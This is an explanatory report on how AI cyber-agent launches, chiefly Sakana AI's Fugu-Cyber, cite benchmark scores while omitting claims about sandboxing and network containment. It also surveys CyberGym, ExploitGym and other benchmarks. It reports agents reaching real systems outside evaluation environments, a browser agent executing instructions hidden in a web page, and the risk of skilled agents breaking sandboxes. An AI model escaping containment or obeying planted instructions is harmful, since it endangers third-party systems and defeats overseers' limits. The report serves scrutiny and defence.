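# Cyber benchmark scores and missing containment claims in AI agent launches

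## Cyber scores, agent fleets and containment: what the terms mean

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act over many steps, for example by opening files, running programs and sending requests over a network. Several companies now sell systems in which many agents work on one job at the same time, and advertise them for jobs such as finding software flaws. To show how well a system does this, a company usually cites its score on a cyber benchmark, a fixed set of security tasks such as reproducing known software flaws. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026), for instance, introduced a system of more than 100 agents and reported a success rate of 88.45% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 such tasks.

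Agents that can break into software can also do damage if they reach systems they should not. Containment means the technical limits on what agents can reach and do, such as which computers they can connect to and whose passwords they can use. These limits should hold whatever the agents try. Announcements that give a precise cyber score often don't say what the limits are.

The question is what a reader can infer about containment from such a launch, what a company would have to publish before a reader could infer more, and whether anything obliges the company to publish it. The complaint that companies publish scores in place of containment claims needs testing, because it implies that they owed readers a containment claim and offered a number instead. A reader can't tell from the launch page whether the company describes its limits on another web page, leaves them for the customer to set,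 has reasons to keep them private, or has no limits to describe.

### From a model to a fleet

A language model on its own takes in text, outputs text and stops. It can write a request to run a program, but other software has to run the program. That software is the harness, which gives the model its tools, memory, permissions and budget. The harness carries out each request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again until the job is done or the budget runs out.

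Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, gives the usual definition of an agent as a model plus a harness, but warns that many of these terms have no agreed meaning. Some engineers use "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the loop that executes them, while others call everything outside the model the harness. The broad sense is more useful for reading a launch announcement, because permissions and network settings belong to the software around the model under either vocabulary. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools. A larger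 system may also contain sub-agents and software that orchestrates them.

Testers also use "harness" to mean an evaluation harness, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes as the infrastructure that hands out the tasks, records the steps and grades the results. Anyone who tests "an agent" is testing a model and its agent harness together, so the score applies to the combination.

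An agent fleet is many agents running at once, often under a coordinating model that assigns the work and combines the results. Suppose a small company sells a program for viewing medical scans. In a single request, it asks a paid bug-finding service to find the flaws in its code that an attacker could use.

The request goes to a single address, and to the customer the service looks like one model. Behind the address, a coordinating model splits the code into parts and starts twenty agents. Each agent gets one part, an instruction and two tools (a file reader and a code search). One agent reports that a malformed scan might make the program write past the end of its memory. Another agent is instructed to look for reasons why the report is wrong and finds none. The coordinating model merges the report with two others that describe the same flaw and passes the result to an agent with more powerful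 tools. This agent builds a malformed scan, compiles the program and opens the scan in it to see whether the program crashes. Compiling requires a software library that is missing, so the agent also sends a download request to a server on the internet. The program crashes, and the coordinating model writes up the finding for the customer.

Real products work in much the same way. Microsoft's system has separate stages that prepare the code, scan it, validate the findings, remove duplicates and prove what remains. The validating agents produce arguments for and against each finding, and the proving stage constructs and runs the inputs that should trigger the flaw. *Sakana Fugu*, a coordinating model from the Japanese company Sakana AI, either answers a request directly or assembles a team of other models, and the customer doesn't see the delegation.

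Containment matters most in the example when an agent compiles the program. Until then the agents have only read code, but now one of them is running hostile input on a real computer and opening a connection to someone else's server.

How separate the agents are from one another also matters. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, part of the documentation for a service that runs agents for customers, describes agents that each have an isolated conversation history but share, within a session, the same sandbox (the closed-off environment where their tools run), files and stored credentials. "Isolated" therefore refers only to the conversation history, and each agent can still reach any file that another leaves in the shared folder.

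The service has other kinds of limits. An agent can have at most 25 delegated sub-agents open at a time, not counting agents in the larger background runs. Customers can cap a session's spending, and can connect one listed agent to an outside tool without giving the others access. The documentation also suggests adding a sentence to the agent's instructions that tells it to describe a large run and wait for approval before starting. Anthropic says that nothing enforces this instruction, so unlike the spending cap, it works only if the model follows it.

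### Capability, misuse safeguards and containment

A capability statement describes what the system can do, and a benchmark score is the most familiar example. A misuse safeguard is a measure against harmful users, such as customer vetting, refusals or usage rules. A containment claim states which limits apply to which system, under which conditions. Containment evidence is the tests, records and outside reviews that support the claim.

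The most common limit is a sandbox, a computing environment separated, though seldom completely, from other systems and the internet. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *Sandbox* describes a restricted environment that keeps software from using any system resources except those it is authorized to use. Readers need to know what those exceptions are. In the scan example, the important exception is outbound access, the network connections an agent can open from its environment to other systems. The term "sandbox" covers environments that allow downloads from one library server as well as those that allow connections to the whole internet.

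*How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering article from Anthropic, distinguishes containment from other safeguards. Containment limits what an agent can do, while training, written instructions and classifiers (smaller models that screen inputs or outputs) only influence what it tends to do. Human approval of each step is a separate safeguard, supervision, which depends on people paying attention. Anthropic's users approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw.

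Good misuse safeguards can't replace containment, because a harmful user is only one of the ways things go wrong. Anthropic lists two more: the model may take a harmful action that nobody requested, and an outsider may attack the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a file it will read. The scan company is an honest customer and would pass any vetting, but one of its agents could still connect to the wrong server while looking for a library, or come across planted instructions in borrowed code. If the company's passwords never enter the sandbox, no agent can leak them from there, whatever the cause.

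Each of the three kinds of statement can be true when the other two are false. In one version of the scan company's service, the fleet finds nearly every flaw in a benchmark, but the seller lets anyone sign up, the model refuses nothing, and the agents run on a machine with open internet access and the customer's administrator password. Only the capability statement is true. In a second version, the seller checks every customer's identity and trains the model to refuse requests to attack strangers, but the fleet misses most flaws and still runs on the open machine. Only the statement about misuse safeguards is true. In a third version, the agents run in a sandbox that holds a copy of the code, with no passwords and no outbound access. The containment statement can be true even if the fleet finds no flaws and the seller accepts criminals as customers.

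Launch posts often put a score next to a misuse safeguard, which can give the impression that safety has been covered. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu-Cyber*, for example, reports an 86.9% CyberGym score alongside a usage policy and manual approval of each applicant, but neither safeguard limits what an approved customer's agents can reach. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of the research, explains that a score describes performance under fixed conditions, not the containment around the model, and that a filter can block behaviour at one moment without containing an agent that already has a computer to work on. NIST also treats containment and misuse separately. It asked companies how they could constrain the environments in which agents act, and told them not to send comments on the misuse of agents for cyberattacks.

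Cyber skill also affects containment in a way the scan example doesn't show, because a sandbox is software and software has flaws. A sandbox that contained a weak agent may not contain one that is very good at finding those flaws. A high cyber score therefore raises the standard that containment has to meet, though it isn't evidence that the containment is poor.

### Evaluation environments and production

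A containment claim applies to a particular set of machines. An evaluation environment is the set of systems where someone tests a model. Production is the set of systems where customers or staff use the product for real work.

Testers often switch off misuse safeguards in an evaluation environment to find the most a model can do, which refusals would hide. Siddik describes two cases from 2026 in which agents reached real systems outside the test. In one, OpenAI ran a cyber evaluation without the classifiers it uses in production and restricted network access to an internal proxy for software packages. In the other, Anthropic ran evaluations in an outside partner's environment. Siddik concludes that the evaluation environment is part of the security boundary. The developer or an outside tester usually runs the environment, and when they share the work, each may assume the other has checked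 the network.

In production, the machines that carry out an agent's actions may belong to the AI company, the user, a business customer or a cloud provider. When Anthropic's model Claude runs code in the claude.ai chat service, it uses a temporary container on Anthropic's side. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, runs on the user's computer. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a split arrangement that business customers can choose, in which the model runs on Anthropic's side and requests an action, and a program on the customer's infrastructure carries it out and sends back the result. The customer can hire a cloud provider for that part. In the setup described in Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents*, Cloudflare supplies the sandboxes and the controls on outbound access, while Anthropic runs the agent's loop.

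Anthropic's *Security model*, which covers the self-hosted arrangement, makes the customer responsible for containment, including network restrictions, tool permissions and isolating the tools from one another. Anthropic does not inspect the customer's sandbox and says that its "security boundary stops at the sandbox." If the scan company sets no network restrictions, a compromised tool can contact any server on the internet without any failure in Anthropic's own security.

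So a developer can describe its own servers truthfully and completely and still be unable to describe the firewall around a customer's agents. A claim about one environment also doesn't carry over to another. Strong containment in a test laboratory is not evidence of strong containment in the product, or vice versa, because the two may have different tools, credentials and network rules.

### The documents a reader will meet

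The launch post is the company's announcement. It is short, it addresses customers, and it is where the benchmark score usually appears.

A system card is a developer's report on a model's test results and safeguards. It is longer and more careful than a launch announcement, but it often covers only the model, while the customer is buying a model inside a harness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public record for 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025 and found agent-specific system cards for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

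A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A framework applies to the company, though it may not be binding, and is unlikely to include the network settings of a particular product. The index records a reference to a framework of this general kind for half of its agents.

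Product documentation is the set of instructions for the engineers who set the system up. It is often the best place to look for containment claims. The shared sandbox, the cap on sub-agents and the customer's responsibility for outbound access all come from Anthropic's documentation pages. A company that makes no containment claim in a launch post may still have made one in its documentation.

The index also allows a rough first check on whether scores are being published in place of containment claims. Staufer and colleagues found public documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for nine of the 30 agents, and published capability benchmarks for nine. If scores were simply replacing containment claims across the market, we would expect more than nine agents to have them. However, the agents with published benchmark scores often had no published safety evaluation, which gives the replacement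 claim some support. The index can't settle the question for cyber launches, because it leaves out specialised products and the benchmarks it counted were for coding and computer use.

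## How to sort the claims in a product launch

Launch posts mix statements about what a product can do, who may use it and what its agents can reach. A reader can separate them in five steps.

1. Copy out every sentence that bears on safety, including those outside the part of the post headed "safety" or "responsibility".
2. Mark each sentence as capability, misuse safeguard or containment.
3. Work out where the agents' tools run, since whoever controls those machines is usually in the best position to limit them.
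4. If one of the three kinds is missing, look for it in the system card, the usage policy, the terms of service and the product documentation. Note the date and version of each document.
5. Write down the result. If the search turned up nothing, write "none found" and list the documents.

The marking in step 2 is easier if the reader asks what event would make each sentence false. "Our system reproduces 87% of known flaws" is false if the system reproduces fewer, so it is a capability claim. "We approve every customer" is false if someone gets an account without approval, so it describes a misuse safeguard. "Agents cannot connect to the internet" is false if any agent connects, even if the customer is honest and no harm follows, so it is a containment claim. None of these events would make "We are committed to safety" false. That sentence should stay unmarked, because marking it as containment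 would credit the company with a claim it hasn't made.

Claims about human review are the hardest to place. They can describe supervision, where a person approves the agent's steps, or quality control, where a person checks its findings afterwards. Both are useful, but neither sets a technical limit, so these claims belong in a separate note.

"None found" is a weaker claim than "none". Staufer and colleagues made the same distinction in the AI Agent Index, writing "none found" where they could find no public information, "none" where they had confirmed that a feature was absent, and "not applicable" where the question didn't fit the product. Even a company with an excellent firewall gets "none found" if it has never mentioned the firewall publicly.

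### The Fugu-Cyber launch post

On 21 July 2026, Sakana AI launched Fugu-Cyber, a version of its Fugu coordinating model for security work. Most of the post is about capability. It opens with scores of 86.9% on CyberGym and 72.1% on CTI-REALM, which tests whether agents can turn reports about attackers into working detection rules. Sakana AI calls these results comparable to those of GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos-Preview, two rival models with strong security skills. The post also describes the pool of agents behind a single address, which is a capability claim because it explains how the system gets its results. The risk Sakana AI mentions avoiding here is dependence on a single supplier.

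Sakana AI uses the scores as a selling point. It puts them at the top of the post, next to the comparison with rivals. It doesn't use them to argue for caution or explain what an attacker could do with such a system, and it complains of "fearmongering" about the cyber capabilities of frontier models. It also doesn't offer the scores as reassurance by suggesting that a system so good at security must itself be secure.

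It also plays down its own scores, calling high marks on an evaluation "only the beginning of the story". It says that large organisations, including major banks, often struggle to get results from such models without security specialists and deep integration with their own code, and that a model deployed on its own will produce false positives. These are still capability statements, but they make the claim more modest, which is useful to a buyer.

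Sakana AI deserves credit for writing that when an AI system reports a possible flaw, specialised sub-agents and people must confirm that it would trigger in a real environment before anyone proposes a patch. This check protects the customer from false alarms and needless patches, but it doesn't limit what the agents can reach while they look for the flaw. If anything, it adds to the need for containment, because someone has to run the hostile input to see whether it works.

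It is also unclear which customers get the check. Sakana AI says sound deployments need it, and describes it as part of what its enterprise team builds with major Japanese institutions. Customers who buy only the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, would presumably have to arrange their own checking.

Sakana AI comes close to a containment claim in one sentence, where it writes that it is building "the infrastructure required to use it safely." That infrastructure could well include a sandbox and a firewall, but the sentence names no limit. It would still be true if an agent connected to the wrong server, so the sentence stays unmarked.

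The "Responsible Deployment" section covers only misuse safeguards. A usage policy prohibits offensive misuse. Applicants fill in a form with their intended use and verified contact details, and staff review each application by hand.

The post contains many capability statements, two or three misuse safeguards and a useful passage on quality control, but no containment claim. The next step is to find out who could have made one.

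### Where Fugu-Cyber's tools run

Sakana AI hosts the coordinating model, but the commands the agents request can run on the customer's machine. According to Sakana AI's setup guide, *Get Started*, one command installs Fugu into Codex or Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic. The guide's configuration for Codex lists Fugu-Cyber among the available models and gives it tools for running commands and editing files. Customers with an approved key can also select Fugu-Cyber in Claude Code.

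Suppose the company that sells the medical scan viewer gets its approval and runs Fugu-Cyber inside Codex on a laptop. Codex sends the job and a list of its tools to Sakana AI's address. The coordinating model chooses an agent, which sends back a request to compile the viewer. Codex runs the compiler on the laptop and returns the output, which the system then has to pass to the right agent.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains how this works in Fugu Ultra, the version of Fugu for hard problems. Any agent may call a tool at any time, and the system records which agent made each call so that it can return the result to that agent. In training, the coordinating model could plan workflows of at most five steps, but on tasks with several turns any agent could interact with the user's environment any number of times. The report came out a month before Fugu-Cyber, which may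 differ in the details.

The technical report also describes "agent isolation", which limits the information agents share but could be mistaken for a containment claim. Within a workflow, each agent sees only its own actions and any earlier results the coordinating model passes to it. Sakana AI introduced this separation because the first agent's approach otherwise steered all the later ones, making their contributions redundant. Across workflows, the agents share a memory of earlier tool calls. As in Anthropic's multi-agent service, only the conversation histories are separate, and two agents can still run commands on the same laptop.

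The setup guide contains what Sakana AI calls "agent-conduct safety guards", which are written instructions sent to the model along with the user's request. They tell the model not to run a command that might shut down or restart its working environment, and to warn the user and leave that step to them. They also forbid it to force-stop processes by number from a list it doesn't understand, because it might stop its own. These rules are sensible for keeping a session running, but they don't cover passwords, network connections or other people's computers. They are also instructions rather than enforced limits. Sakana AI ships the same text with all six Fugu models in the configuration, from the everyday version to Fugu-Cyber.

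The rest of the configuration sets the address, the model and how long to wait for slow answers. It also narrows the set of tools by switching off Codex's image generation and apps. It has no sandbox or approval settings, so Codex's defaults should still apply.

Those defaults do amount to a containment claim. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the documentation for Codex, states that the agent runs with network access off unless the user enables it. On a local machine, the operating system enforces a sandbox that typically lets Codex write only to the folder it is working in. Version-control records in that folder stay read-only. An approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask, for instance before it edits a file elsewhere or runs a command that needs the network.

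OpenAI describes a stricter arrangement for the cloud version, which runs in containers that OpenAI manages. A setup phase can use the network to install the software the job needs. The system then removes stored secrets and starts the agent phase, which is offline by default. In the scan example, setup would install the missing library, so the agent would neither need nor be able to contact a download server while compiling the program.

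Most of these sentences pass the test for a containment claim. A single successful connection from a default installation would disprove the network statement, and OpenAI provides a command that lets users run a program inside the sandbox and see what happens. OpenAI also admits to gaps. Codex has an optional filter that restricts traffic to approved web addresses and checks for addresses that secretly lead to private machines. OpenAI writes that this check reduces the risk without eliminating it, and advises customers who expect such attacks to add controls at a lower level of the network.

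Users can also turn all of these protections off. If they enable the network without turning on the filter, which is off by default, commands get unrestricted outbound access. Another setting, which OpenAI labels dangerous, removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts. Customers of a security product have more reason than most to loosen the defaults, because an agent has to reach a web server to test it.

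The scan company gets containment if it runs Fugu-Cyber in Codex with the default settings. But the containment claim comes from OpenAI and is about Codex. Sakana AI doesn't repeat it in the launch post or the setup guide, and a customer who reads only those two documents wouldn't learn that the limits exist or which setting removes them.

The answer changes if the customer connects to the API with its own program. That program decides which tools to offer and runs them, and it has only the limits its programmers build. Other API sellers also leave these limits to the customer. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises API customers to run agent workloads in isolated computers, such as virtual machines, and to allow outbound traffic only to approved addresses. Sakana AI's enterprise team builds the harness jointly with the large institutions it works with, and any limits may appear only in private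 contracts.

Sakana AI couldn't truthfully have said in its launch post that Fugu-Cyber's agents cannot reach the internet, because that depends on where each customer runs them. It could still have stated which parts of the system run on its own servers, what those parts can connect to, and which sandbox settings it recommends for security work. It could also have described the test environment for the two benchmarks, since it either controlled that environment or chose who did.

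### Policies, terms and API documentation

Four more documents could contain the missing containment claim. Sakana AI's *Usage Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 12 June, prohibits accessing other people's systems without authorisation, exploiting vulnerabilities and bypassing access controls. It also prohibits security evaluations without the company's advance written approval. These rules bind the customer, so if an agent broke into a stranger's server by mistake, the policy would help establish who was at fault but wouldn't have stopped the agent. The launch post refers to an updated policy, so the current rules may differ from the June version.

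Sakana AI's *API Platform Terms of Service* (2026), effective from 28 September, makes the user solely responsible for all use or misuse of the service and for the results. Sakana AI also says it doesn't control the third parties whose services it uses and disclaims responsibility for the resulting output. This matters more for an agent fleet than for a single model, because the models behind the API address can include other companies' models. The terms also forbid customers to probe the service for vulnerabilities, so a customer would need permission to check how well Sakana AI contains its own side of the system.

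The API documentation, Sakana AI's *Models*, repeats the two cyber scores and the approval procedure. It explains that customers define the tools the model may call and can add a built-in web search. This search presumably runs on the provider's side, so the customer's sandbox wouldn't restrict it. Sakana AI doesn't list the sites the search can reach or state any sandbox or network limit for Fugu-Cyber.

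The documentation also shows how little the customer can observe. Each answer from Fugu-Cyber comes with a count of the tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) used to coordinate the agents, so the customer can see that this hidden work took place and how much it cost. Sakana AI says on the product page that it deliberately keeps its choice of models and the way it coordinates them secret because they are proprietary. A customer can still log every command that reaches its own machine, but not which company's model it came from.

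The product page also carries a testimonial from a security engineer who gave Fugu one instruction with a defined scope. The engineer reports that Fugu carried out a full security assessment while "staying inside scope and avoiding destructive actions." This describes what the agents did on one occasion, when the engineer had told them to stay in scope. It doesn't show containment, because nothing in the account suggests that the agents would have been unable to leave that scope. The testimonial also predates Fugu-Cyber. Sakana AI used it for the original Fugu launch in June.

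The misuse safeguards also have a weakness, because only Fugu-Cyber requires an application. Fugu Ultra comes with every subscription, starting at $20 a month, and Sakana AI says early users do cybersecurity analysis with it. Whether this matters depends on how much better Fugu-Cyber is than Fugu Ultra at attacking software, which the two scores for Fugu-Cyber don't measure.

The technical report is the nearest thing to a system card in this collection. Its "Model Card" table lists eleven benchmark scores for Fugu and its rivals, but readers generally expect a model card to cover safeguards and limitations too.

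The entry for Fugu-Cyber then lists two benchmark scores, with sensible qualifications, under capability, and a usage policy and manual approval under misuse safeguards. Under containment, it records that no claim was found in the launch post, the product page, the setup guide, the API documentation, the September terms or the June usage policy, though a customer who runs Fugu-Cyber in Codex gets Codex's sandbox by default. Searching before calling a claim absent matters because a reader who stopped at the launch post would have missed that sandbox, the most important limit on what the agents can do.

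### The same procedure on other products

Microsoft's launch of its bug-finding system is the closest match to Fugu-Cyber's. The Microsoft system's CyberGym score is a capability statement and a selling point, and its validating agents are quality control, much like Sakana AI's human checks. Readers can check the documentation for which machine runs the hostile inputs in the proving stage and what else that machine can access.

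The table also includes other kinds of products. Fugu Max is a 2026 addition to the Fugu family that coordinates a large pool of models, including many open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. ChatGPT Agent is OpenAI's assistant for tasks on the web. Comet is Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent, and Breeze is a set of business agents from the software company HubSpot. The entries for these last three products are based on case studies by Staufer and colleagues, which describe the public record at the end of 2025. The Codex entry covers only the documentation page on sandboxing and approvals.

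| Product | Capability | Misuse safeguards | Containment | Role of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu-Cyber | 86.9% on CyberGym, 72.1% on CTI-REALM | Usage policy, manual approval of applicants | None found from Sakana AI; depends on the customer's harness | Selling point |
| Fugu Max | Best overall score on six general benchmarks | Usage policy | None found from Sakana AI; depends on the customer's harness | Selling point |
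| Codex | None on this page | None on this page | Sandbox enforced by the operating system, network off by default | No score |
| ChatGPT Agent | Tests of cyber skill and autonomy in its system card | Tests of policy compliance and of attempts to defeat refusals | Hosted virtual computer, terminal with limited network access | Warning |
| Comet | No benchmark results found | Not covered in the case study | None found | No score |
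| Breeze | Not covered in the case study | Filter around the model | Tool permissions and user roles; acts mainly on internal databases | No score; certificates as reassurance |

ChatGPT Agent has at least one entry of each kind. OpenAI tests its cyber skill alongside its potential to help with biological or nuclear weapons, so a high score on these tests counts as a hazard, whereas a launch post presents a high score on much the same skill as good news. The tone of a launch is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous the system is, and readers can find the warning in the system card.

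The Codex page describes containment in detail but gives no benchmark score, while Fugu-Cyber's launch post gives a score without detailing containment. OpenAI wrote its page for people setting up a product they already have, whereas Sakana AI wrote its post for people deciding whether to apply. Because the intended readers differ, this contrast doesn't show that OpenAI is open about containment and Sakana AI is not, though that may be true. A fair comparison would be between two launch posts or two setup guides. OpenAI's setup guide covers containment much better. It explains what the sandbox blocks, how to test it and how to switch it off, while Sakana AI's guide leaves containment to the host program.

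Comet is a more worrying case than Fugu-Cyber because Perplexity makes the browser in which the agent acts, so it can't say that containment depends on a customer's harness, as Sakana AI can. Staufer and colleagues place Comet at the top of their autonomy scale because it needs no further approval once the user has given it a task. They found no safety evaluation specific to the agent, no outside testing and no containment beyond measures against planted instructions. In 2025, security researchers showed that Comet could execute text from a malicious web page as commands.

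HubSpot's Breeze agents show that a product can have containment without using the term. They work mostly with a customer's own databases and tools, and the customer chooses what each agent may do. Staufer and colleagues call this a natural sandbox because it limits the harm an agent can do outside the customer's company. HubSpot's evidence is weaker than its design. It reports compliance certificates and a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, but gives neither the test's method nor its results. A compliance certificate for a business product, like a benchmark score for a security product, can be accurate without showing what an agent can reach.

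Anthropic's documents separate the categories more clearly than most. The *Usage Policy* lists misuse safeguards: monitoring, account suspension, real-time blocks on some outputs, and a Cyber Verification Program through which vetted security professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards. The company's containment claims are in its engineering article on how it contains Claude and in the product documentation. Professionals who pass the vetting get a model that refuses less, but the sandbox stays the same, so safety depends more on containment when they use the model.

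### How common the omission is

The AI Agent Index is a better guide to how often companies leave out containment than a handful of products, because Staufer and colleagues applied the same questions to every product. They used AI research tools to help find 95 candidates, then narrowed these to 30. Each product had to be able to work with little supervision, pursue complex goals, change things in its environment and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be important, as measured by heavy public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had joined one of several industry groups or commitments. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skill and general in purpose. The final 30 were 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business tasks.

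Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in all, using only public documents and what they could see in demonstrations and accounts. Each researcher handled certain fields across all the agents, so the same person judged every sandbox. A second person reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% replied at all, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments.

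The omission was common. Of the 30 agents, 21 had no documented sandboxing and 25 had no disclosed internal safety results. Only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex had documented third-party testing, and there was no information about such testing for 23 of the others.

Information is missing much more often for safety than for other subjects. Staufer and colleagues found no information for about 17% of all fields, but for 56% of those on safety, evaluation and social impact (135 of 240). The share was highest for business platforms, at 66%, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Seven of the 13 business platforms described guardrails that customers could set up but no sandboxing or containment. Fugu-Cyber is similar in that the seller provides the agents and the limits depend on the customer's setup.

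These figures support the claim that most prominent agents lack a public containment claim, but not that most are uncontained. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests of their own, and a company may have controls it never describes. The low response rate makes this harder to judge. Most companies didn't take the opportunity to point to documents the researchers had missed, perhaps because they had nothing to add or because nobody answered the email.

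The figures also don't show how many companies publish a score and omit containment, which is the pattern at issue. Nine agents have benchmark scores and nine have documented sandboxing, but these totals don't show how much the two groups overlap, so anywhere from zero to nine agents could have a score and no documented sandbox. Agents with published scores often lack safety evaluations, but that doesn't show whether they lack sandboxes, because a product can have one without the other.

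The count also gives an agent the same credit for one sentence about a virtual machine as for a page like OpenAI's, which describes defaults, exceptions and known gaps. Probably fewer than nine agents, therefore, have a containment claim that a customer could rely on.

The index excludes specialised products, so it doesn't show how security products compare with the average. Their sellers might be more open, since their customers know what to ask, or less open, since they have more reason to keep their defences private. The index's researchers also searched only in English and Mandarin, and they warn that this may understate the openness of companies that publish in other languages. For a Japanese company such as Sakana AI, "none found" should be treated as provisional until someone has searched the Japanese documents too.

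## What a cyber benchmark score shows about a system

Fugu-Cyber solved 86.9% of CyberGym's tasks. To interpret that score, a buyer needs to know what the tasks involve and what counts as passing.

### How CyberGym produces a score

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. Google's testing service OSS-Fuzz found them by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs, and the projects had already fixed them. The median codebase has 387,491 lines, and the median fix changes seven lines.

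In the standard version of the task, called Level 1, the agent gets the source code from before the fix, a short description of the flaw and a running copy of the program. It has to write an input, such as a malformed image, that triggers the flaw. It can submit an input, see whether the program crashes, and try again. Only the submission it marks as final counts (*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, 2026).

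The grader runs the agent's final input on two copies of the program, one from before the fix and one from after. Both copies contain sanitizers, checks that stop the program when it misuses memory. The agent passes if the old copy crashes and the fixed copy doesn't. An input that crashes both copies fails because it has usually hit some other flaw.

In one run that Wang and colleagues describe, GPT-4.1 had to attack a function that reads MNG image files. According to the description, the flaw appeared when one part of the file was shorter than five bytes. The agent searched the code for the function and found a sample MNG file. The tool for viewing the file's raw bytes was missing, so the agent installed one. Its first malformed file had no effect. The agent then added one byte, and the program read past the end of a block of memory and crashed.

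The test is strict enough to count some valuable work as failure. Across all their runs, Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that also crashed the fixed copy. These inputs scored nothing, but they led to the discovery of nine previously unreported flaws.

CyberGym scores have risen quickly. The best systems solved about 20% of the tasks in mid-2025, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 83.1% in April 2026. In August, the security company TrendAI announced 97% for a system that combines seven models from four providers, in a press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *TrendAI™ Ranks First on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (2026). Ant Group took first place in September with 98.5%, according to the Chinese news outlet 钛媒体's *蚂蚁集团AI安全实验室登顶CyberGym榜单，漏洞验证成功率98.5%*.

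Small differences between scores at this level mean little. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security vendor depthfirst, explains that some of the remaining failures come from the benchmark itself, such as when the description of a flaw doesn't match the fix. The gap between 90% and 95% may therefore reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill. depthfirst plans to publish its own evaluation method, so it has an interest in retiring this one, but its argument is sound. The Berkeley group behind CyberGym has also introduced a successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), with 920 flaws that an agent must find, trigger and patch.

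### What other cyber benchmarks measure

CyberGym tests only whether an agent can crash a program, which falls far short of a break-in. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an input that triggers a known flaw and tests whether it can turn that input into a working attack. Each of the 898 targets holds a secret string that the agent can read only by running code it has no permission to run. A second AI agent then reviews the record to check that the attack used the intended flaw. With two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120. The newer GPT-6 Astra reaches 42.4%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

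Cybench is older and easier, with 40 challenges from four hacking competitions. It no longer separates the best models. Claude Mythos Preview and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 both solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

Microsoft's CTI-REALM measures a defensive skill, writing detection rules. A high score is useful to a security team, but it shows little about whether the agent could break into anything. Skills in this field don't transfer as well as one might expect. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), for example, found that models' knowledge of security didn't imply an ability to attack or defend.

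The FrontierCyber benchmark comes closest to real attacks. Its challenges, described in Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, use real phones, databases and network services, where nobody has planted a flaw or told the agent where to look. For every run, Irregular, a company that tests AI models, sets the system under attack, the goal (such as reading a phone's messages) and the agent's starting position, including its tools and budget. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest group.

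GPT-6 Astra's score of 38% on FrontierCyber is more impressive than a score of 100% on Cybench, so percentages from different benchmarks can't be compared directly.

### What changes a score when the model stays the same

Two scores for the same model on the same benchmark can differ widely, often because of the harness. A Fudan University agent that uses only DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a cheap Chinese model, solved 1,374 of CyberGym's tasks, or 91.2%. That is 14.5% better than DeepSeek's own result with the same model, according to 江 (2026), in *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二*. The full run cost less than 5,000 yuan, roughly $700.

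A score also depends on how much reasoning and time the model is allowed. When Wang and colleagues let GPT-5 reason more on a sample of 300 CyberGym tasks, its success rate rose from 7.7% to 22.0%. Extra time helps some models more than others. On ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well beyond the two-hour limit when the researchers extended it to six hours.

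Some testers also count the best of several tries. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* runs each combination of model and harness three times per challenge and counts the best run. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task on each independent run has an 87.5% chance of solving it at least once in three runs. Pooling results from different agents also raises the score. Four harnesses running GPT-4.1 had similar CyberGym scores, but together they solved 18.4% of the tasks, nearly twice as many as the best one alone.

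The information an agent starts with also makes a large difference to its score. GPT-4.1 solved about 9% of CyberGym's tasks at Level 1, where it got both the code and the description, but only 3.5% when it got the code alone. BB Arena, a benchmark of web flaws, withholds the source code as well. The best model solves 22 of its 100 tasks, according to BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026). The two benchmarks use different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but a buyer whose agents will face systems without source code should give the BB Arena score more weight than a Level 1 score.

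Testers can also weaken the target. ExploitGym's headline results come from programs with standard defences, such as the random placement of code in memory, switched off. With the defences on, Claude Mythos Preview solved 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved without them.

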